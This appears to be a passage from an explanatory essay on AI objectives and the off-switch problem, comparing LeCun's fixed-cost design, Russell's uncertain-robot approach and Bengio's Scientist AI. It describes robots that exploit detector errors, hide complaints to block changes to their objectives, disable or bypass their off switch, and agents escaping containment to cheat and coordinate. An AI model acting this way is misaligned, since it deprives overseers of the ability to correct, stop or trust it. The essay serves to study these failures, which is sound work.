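The robot would then look for situations that get good scores from this network. In Byrnes's grimmest example, it straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin until they thank it. This gets a good score because the network detects human company, joy and praise, and no pain. In a milder example, the robot finds that films of happy people also get good scores, and that adding certain odd textures to the films improves the scores further.

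Neural networks often make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and a planner makes this worse by searching for low-cost plans. Suppose the detector wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. It will almost certainly catch a single harmful plan, but if the robot searches through a million of them, about 100 will get through, and the robot will choose one of those if it has a lower cost than every safe plan. A hard constraint does not help, because the detector determines which plans satisfy it. The critic is a second source of such errors, since it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any it was trained on.

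One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal description of the scene rather than raw video, and that this might be harder to fool with odd textures. LeCun's paper supports this reading of the design. Byrnes agreed that the detector might make fewer errors but saw no reason for them to disappear. He also thought labelling would become harder, because people would have to score internal variables they might not understand. For example, if somebody feels physically well but is psychologically distressed, the right score depends on which of these the variables represent. Finally, the world model keeps learning, so the meaning of its variables may change while the detector that reads them stays frozen, because LeCun requires that the intrinsic cost never change.

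Designers could also penalise the machine for entering unfamiliar situations. Byrnes saw some promise in this, but expected the obvious versions to stop the machine from learning new things or doing research. He did not claim the problem was impossible to solve. People have innate drives too and are sometimes kind, which suggests some workable set of costs exists. His criticism is also weaker against a rule about knives than against a guardrail for empathy.

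### From updatable objectives to a fixed core

In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun wanted engineers to be able to change a machine's objective. In 2022 he wrote that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. His wording makes no exception for the machine's makers, though he may have meant only that the machine and outsiders should be unable to tamper with it.

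Some of the flexibility moved to the critic. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, compare changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. The 2022 paper also allows the critic to include costs the machine infers from watching experts. But the critic mainly forecasts the intrinsic cost. It can learn that stealing is costly if stealing leads to something the intrinsic cost already counts, such as human displeasure. If the intrinsic cost contains a mistake, an accurate critic will reproduce it in its forecasts.

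A fixed core therefore preserves its designers' mistakes. Making the core changeable can lead the planner to resist corrections, because it judges every plan by its current costs. Suppose a cleaning robot's objective counts only dust, and its owners are about to add a cost for noise. The change would make the robot vacuum less and leave 50 more units of dust over the next year. If the robot can prevent the change by hiding the neighbours' complaints at a cost of 1 unit, hiding them is the lower-cost plan under its current objective.

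This happens only if the world model can predict the change and the robot plans far enough ahead for it to matter. A robot that plans only ten seconds ahead has no reason to hide complaints. But LeCun wants machines that plan over long periods, and he included the critic partly to anticipate long-term outcomes.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that makers could leave the intrinsic cost alone while a machine is running and revise it between versions, "very slowly, with governance and caution". This would work if the machine's objective covered only its own time in service, because it would then gain nothing by influencing its successor. It would fail if the cleaning robot's objective covered dust in the house next year, whichever robot is cleaning, because the robot would then have a reason to hide its faults from the people writing the next version. Slow revision also leaves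 known mistakes in place for longer. The commenter thought even the world model might have to stay much the same for five years at a time so that people could keep up.

Designers could instead lock the cost module so that only they can edit it. That would stop the robot from rewriting its own objective, but not from misleading the designers. LeCun's guardrail of submission to humans is meant to cover such cases, but it would need a detector for every form of interference, including forms nobody has thought of.

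### Facebook's feed

Even when a machine does nothing to resist, its owners may fail to correct it. In 2019 LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook's News Feed, the list of posts each user sees. LeCun wrote that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier, had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier, and had favoured content shared by friends. Russell replied that the feed was not very smart but was powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day. He was glad the company could reset the objective, but he assumed the feed was still optimising a fixed one, inside a corporation that maximised profit and that nobody could switch off.

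In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that product teams would stop focusing on "relevant content" and aim for "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Metz (2021), in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, described internal documents showing that Facebook built the first version of a scoring system for these interactions in little over a month, partly by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. Interactions between strangers counted for less than those between friends.

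An angry reaction was therefore worth five likes. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the new ranking slowed a fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, but company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it produced comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Researchers had raised these problems internally by November 2018 and again in April 2019, months before LeCun cited the shift towards friends' content as a correction. The internal documents became public only in 2021.

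Facebook made further corrections. In spring 2020 it reduced the weight of predicted reshares for posts about health and civic matters, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. Later that year it planned to cut the value of an angry reaction from 1.5 points to zero. But according to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the reshare change to other subjects, as staff had proposed, if it meant a significant loss of interactions. Facebook told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

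The memos do not settle how much the ranking changed politics, since some of the evidence is parties' accounts of their own behaviour. They do show that the company replaced one flawed objective with another and took about two years to make a partial repair. LeCun was right that engineers could change the objective, and the feed itself did nothing to prevent the changes. But Russell was right that the new objective was also flawed and that the company's interest in engagement got in the way of fixing it.

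### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed this kind of failure mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people value several qualities of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one quality only by reducing another.

Their example is a content feed with four qualities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Its total value to the designers is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four numbers may add up to no more than 100. The objective counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no quality can fall below zero:

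| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot improves the feed, because the qualities in its objective were scarce. After the midpoint, the total value falls and the feed ends up worse than it began, but designers who watched only the robot's score would miss the decline because the score keeps rising.

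Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can happen with any fixed objective that omits something people value, however the robot optimises it. The losses have no limit if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted quality can fall low enough. A hard guardrail that kept diversity at 5 or above would protect diversity, but not any quality the designers had forgotten.

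They also showed that updating the objective can prevent the loss. People first give the robot an objective that includes the qualities they would gain most from increasing, let it work for a while, and then revise the list. In the table, people would change the objective or stop the robot once all four qualities reached 5. This result supports LeCun's 2019 position better than his 2022 proposal for a fixed core.

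The guarantee has conditions. The robot must not waste resources, for instance by destroying a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. If it might, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. People must be able to see what is happening to the qualities they care about, and the robot must change the world slowly enough for them to react, a concern Bengio raised at the end of the 2019 thread. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder people from adjusting its objective. Their model assumes this cooperation, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Russell had earlier used the off-switch game to try to explain why a robot would cooperate.

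## Machines that are unsure of their objective

The off-switch game has two players, a robot and the human it works for. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what that utility is. Suppose the robot could clear out its owner's garage. The owner might be glad of the space or upset to lose the boxes, so the value of the action to the owner, U, could be positive or negative. The owner knows U but cannot write it down for the robot. The robot moves first and has three choices:

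1. It can act at once, leaving the owner no chance to stop it. Both players get U.
2. It can switch itself off. Both get 0.
3. It can defer, which means announcing the plan and waiting. Both get U if the owner lets it go ahead, and 0 if the owner switches it off.

Suppose the robot believes that U, the action's value to the owner, is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and +60. Acting without deferring is then worth 10 on average. If the robot defers, a rational owner allows the action only when U is positive. That happens with probability 0.6, and U then averages 30, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Deferring is worth 8 more because the owner blocks the action when U is negative, which happens with probability 0.4 and would cause an average loss of 20.

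Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. With a rational human, the robot's gain from deferring, compared with its next best choice, is the smaller of two quantities:

- (probability that U is positive) × (average U when it is positive)
- (probability that U is negative) × (average loss when it is negative)

In the garage example, these are 18 and 8, so the gain is 8. The gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Even a robot that is 99% sure its owner wants the garage cleared does slightly better by asking, because the model includes no penalty for asking.

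### Being switched off as evidence

A safeguard term doesn't change the robot's estimate of how much its task is worth, but in the off-switch game the owner's decision does. Before the owner decides, the robot expects U, the worth of clearing the garage, to be 10. If a rational owner then reaches for the switch, U must be negative. The robot's estimate drops to −20, so being switched off now serves its objective better than clearing the garage.

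With an uncertain robot, the designers do not have to list the locked door and the other routes around a penalty, because every way of keeping the owner from the switch gives up the same 8. The uncertain robot also has a reason to keep its switch working, whereas a robot rewarded for being shut down is at best indifferent.

Uncertainty alone would not produce this result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot in an ordinary MDP that cannot learn more about its reward can ignore its uncertainty and treat the average reward as certain. The human's decision must also depend on U. If a coin toss decided whether the robot was switched off, deferring would be worth only 5, and the robot would do better to act. A robot that treats its owner as a random hazard, like lightning, has the same reasons as the coffee robot to disable the switch.

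LeCun could fairly answer that this is still a hard-wired objective. Russell's design rests on three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Designers have to build in all three, but they leave open the content of the preferences, which the standard model treats as known.

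### Owners who make mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the value of U. Deferring is then worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e. Acting is still worth 10, so the robot bypasses the owner once e exceeds about 0.31. If the robot is instead certain that U is +10, deferring is worth 10(1 − e), so it bypasses the owner if there is any chance of a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider some bypasses acceptable. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which helps the robot's owner. In one version of the garage example, the owner gets about 14% of decisions wrong, mostly when U is close to zero. Deferring is then worth about 16.5, compared with about 14.4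 if the same number of errors were spread evenly across all values of U.

Whether the robot defers also depends on which kind of mistake its supervisor makes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to any belief about U and gives separate error rates for good and bad actions. Under its formula, if the garage owner approves every action, good or bad, deferring is worth exactly 10 and the robot loses nothing by asking. If the owner stops every bad action but also half the good ones, deferring is worth 9 and the robot bypasses them, even though most people would want someone supervising a dangerous machine to be cautious.

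Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, objected that the 2017 model treats an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise their own utility, and that its robot never learns anything about preferences. In their version, the human first sends a message stating preferences between options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these to estimate the human's tastes and then decides whether to serve a new recipe, do nothing or ask. They proved that a robot will defer to a fallible human only if it is still uncertain after reading the message, though uncertainty does not guarantee deference.

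Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred to the human. Robots that also tracked the uncertainty in their estimate sometimes deferred, even when they calculated that uncertainty only roughly. The researchers concluded that designers should avoid learning methods that don't measure uncertainty, which they say include ordinary neural networks trained to give one answer.

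Penalising a robot for asking its owner makes it less likely to defer. If each question reduces its payoff by 1, a robot certain that U is +10 gets 9 by deferring, even to a perfect owner, and 10 by acting, so it acts. The uncertain robot would still defer with a penalty of nearly 8. People who want a working off switch should therefore avoid penalising a machine for asking, though this is hard to do in a commercial product.

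### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Russell helped to relax this assumption in a paper by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, somebody wants to delete some files and has either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only the human knows which. The robot has obtained code that works on one of the two versions, and only the robot knows which version that is. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

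| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Human has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, because the two possible results average −1. A human with version 2.0 should agree, because they average +2. The expected payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the robot runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code can at worst fail harmlessly, and a human who is asked knows that the question concerns the newer code. Under this plan, which is the best one, the robot acts without asking the human half the time, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

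Here the robot could tell the human which code it has. The human would then make the right choice in every case, for an expected payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that such full disclosure always allows the robot to defer without loss. But a robot that has read far more than its owner cannot pass on everything it knows, and they found that either limited communication or giving the human more information can sometimes make the best robot defer less.

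### When there is little left to learn

The robot defers because it learns about U from the human's decision, so it has less reason to defer if it can learn about U in another way. Suppose it could learn U exactly by reading its owner's diary, which would reduce its payoff by 1. Reading the diary would be worth 18 − 1 = 17, while deferring to an owner who is wrong a tenth of the time is worth 15.4. The robot would do best to disable the switch, read the diary and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this as an important limitation of their model.

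The same thing happens gradually as a robot gets to know its owner. In the table below, its best guess stays at +10 while the range of values it considers possible narrows:

| Range the robot considers possible | Value of deferring to a perfect owner | Error rate above which it bypasses the owner |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 18 | 31% |
| −20 to +40 | 13.3 | 20% |
| −10 to +30 | 11.25 | 10% |
| 0 to +20 | 10 | 0% |

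By the last row, the robot ignores anyone who ever makes a mistake. This is less alarming if the robot has learned its owner's preferences correctly, because it then does what the owner wants. But the owner may still know a fact that the robot doesn't, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that even a robot with perfect knowledge of its owner's preferences could need an off switch.

The danger is a robot that has become certain of something false. Suppose the boxes hold a dead parent's letters and clearing them out would be worth −30, but the robot's designers only allowed for preferences about floor space and resale value. No evidence will lead the robot to the right answer, because that answer is not among the ones it considers. It may settle on a range of 0 to +20 and treat the owner's protests as mistakes. Designers who use Russell's method no longer have to list every harmful action,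 but they must give the robot a range of possible preferences wide enough to include the real ones. That may be easier, since a range can cover values nobody has spelled out, but a forgotten value can still cause trouble.

Making the robot permanently unsure does not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an underconfident machine is not much use, even though an overconfident one is hard to correct. If its designers make the robot believe that U lies between −140 and +160, for example, it will keep deferring to an owner who is wrong 40% of the time. Deferring to that owner is really worth 7.6, less than the 10 from acting. The researchers also found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

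The philosopher Sven Neth challenged the theorem more directly in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). The theorem's proof works like the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Neth argues that a robot might not defer because it might not value learning, or because, even if it did, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The first reason would apply to a robot that judged every option by its worst possible outcome. With an owner who errs once in a hundred times, deferring is worth 17.74 on average but −40 at worst, so this robot would switch itself off without asking. The second reason depends on how reliable the robot thinks its owner is. If it wrongly believes that an owner who never errs is mistaken 40% of the time, it bypasses them.

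Neth discussed the paper at a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre. Russell and his co-authors had already accepted parts of the criticism. The 2016 paper left the effects of a wrong model to later work, and Russell co-wrote the paper on private information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites another result by Russell, Hadfield-Menell and others that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. Russell never meant his robot to obey unconditionally. The theorem explains why a machine might have an incentive to accept correction, which no safeguard term does, but it does not guarantee that people can always switch the machine off.

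### Bengio's predictor without goals

In 2019 Bengio sided with learned objectives over hard rules and read Russell's book, but he kept working on making AI smarter. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he had believed the danger was far off and had wanted to feel good about his work. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer ignore the danger when he thought about his children's future. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview. Fortune (2026) reported that he had become much more optimistic.

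Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It puts the uncertainty in a separate system that only predicts, whereas Russell puts it inside the robot that acts. Bengio compares this system to the laws of physics, which describe what will happen without favoring any outcome.

*World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes on a talk he gave in Montreal, describes how he would train the predictor. A language model trained on the sentence "the earth is flat" becomes slightly more likely to write it. The predictor would instead receive the true statement that a certain author wrote that sentence. It would then have to explain why the author wrote it and estimate the probability that the earth is flat. The aim is a system that people can ask what is true, rather than one that tells them what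 somebody might say, as a language model does.

A predictor could still acquire goals by accident. If training rewarded accurate forecasts without any restriction, a system that forecast share prices might learn to make forecasts that move the market and so come true. Bengio's training rules are meant to prevent this by scoring predictions only against data that already exist. He also argues that goal-seeking is very unlikely to arise by chance, because reaching a goal takes many coordinated steps. If a random move in Go has a 1% chance of being right, the chance of 100 right moves in a row is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. This argument is persuasive about random errors, but training is not random and keeps whatever improves the score, so the argument depends on the training rules not rewarding the system for influencing events.

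The first use would be as a guardrail for agents that nobody fully trusts. The predictor would estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause various kinds of harm, and the system would block the action if that probability were too high. Ideally, the predictor would average over every explanation that fits the data. Suppose there is a 95% probability that a theory implying a new chemical is harmless is correct, and a 5% probability that a theory implying it is deadly is correct. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would approve the chemical. Bengio's predictor would give a 5% chance of disaster, which is above any sensible limit, so the system would block it. As in the off-switch game, a machine that accounts for its uncertainty is safer than one that relies on a single best estimate.

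People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. Bengio's own 2019 objection that learned judges tend to be biased also applies to the predictor. He now answers that the predictor's confident statements would be honest, although it might withhold information. Honesty helps against deception, but it does not help when the predictor is mistaken about an unfamiliar plan, unless its uncertainty rises in exactly those cases.

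### Whether AI needs objectives

According to *World Modeling Workshop 2026*, LeCun told the same Montreal workshop on 5 February 2026 that guardrails in the planning process cannot be circumvented, whereas some prompt can always get past a language model's training. Later that month, Bengio argued at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives. He offered an idealised human scientist as the model for such systems.

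LeCun answered in a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*. "I completely disagree with the whole premise," he wrote, because he did not think a system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but for the opposite reason. In his view, they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

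The two men disagreed partly because they used the word "objective" differently. Bengio's predictor does have an objective in LeCun's sense, since its training rewards it for explaining the data well. But it is supposed to have no preference about how the world turns out. A weather forecast is useful without such a preference, so LeCun's claim is too strong as stated. He is right, though, that a machine needs something to choose its actions if it is to fetch coffee.

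LeCun's account of language models is harder to accept. Bengio thinks they pick up goals nobody intended, both from imitating people and from training that rewards them for pleasing people. His September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. LeCun might call this emulation too, but a machine that imitates somebody pursuing a goal can do the same damage as one that has the goal.

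Bengio had already told the Montreal audience that the predictor was a building block on which people could construct agents. In April he admitted to Wiblin that he had overemphasised the version without goals and could have explained the idea better. The next step in his programme is an agent that would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose its actions accordingly. He believed that the mathematical guarantees would also hold for the agent, though he had not yet published the mathematics. They would cover harm that the AI does because of its own goals, but not harm that people tell it to do.

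This agent is much closer to LeCun's machine than the February argument suggests. Both predict the results of an action and check them against a goal and a safety requirement before acting. LeCun would hard-wire the cost that measures harm, while Bengio would rely on a learned predictor that estimates its own uncertainty. Russell's coffee robot is a problem for both designs. If locking the kitchen door makes the coffee more likely to arrive, and the safety requirement covers only injuries, Bengio's agent also has a reason to lock it.
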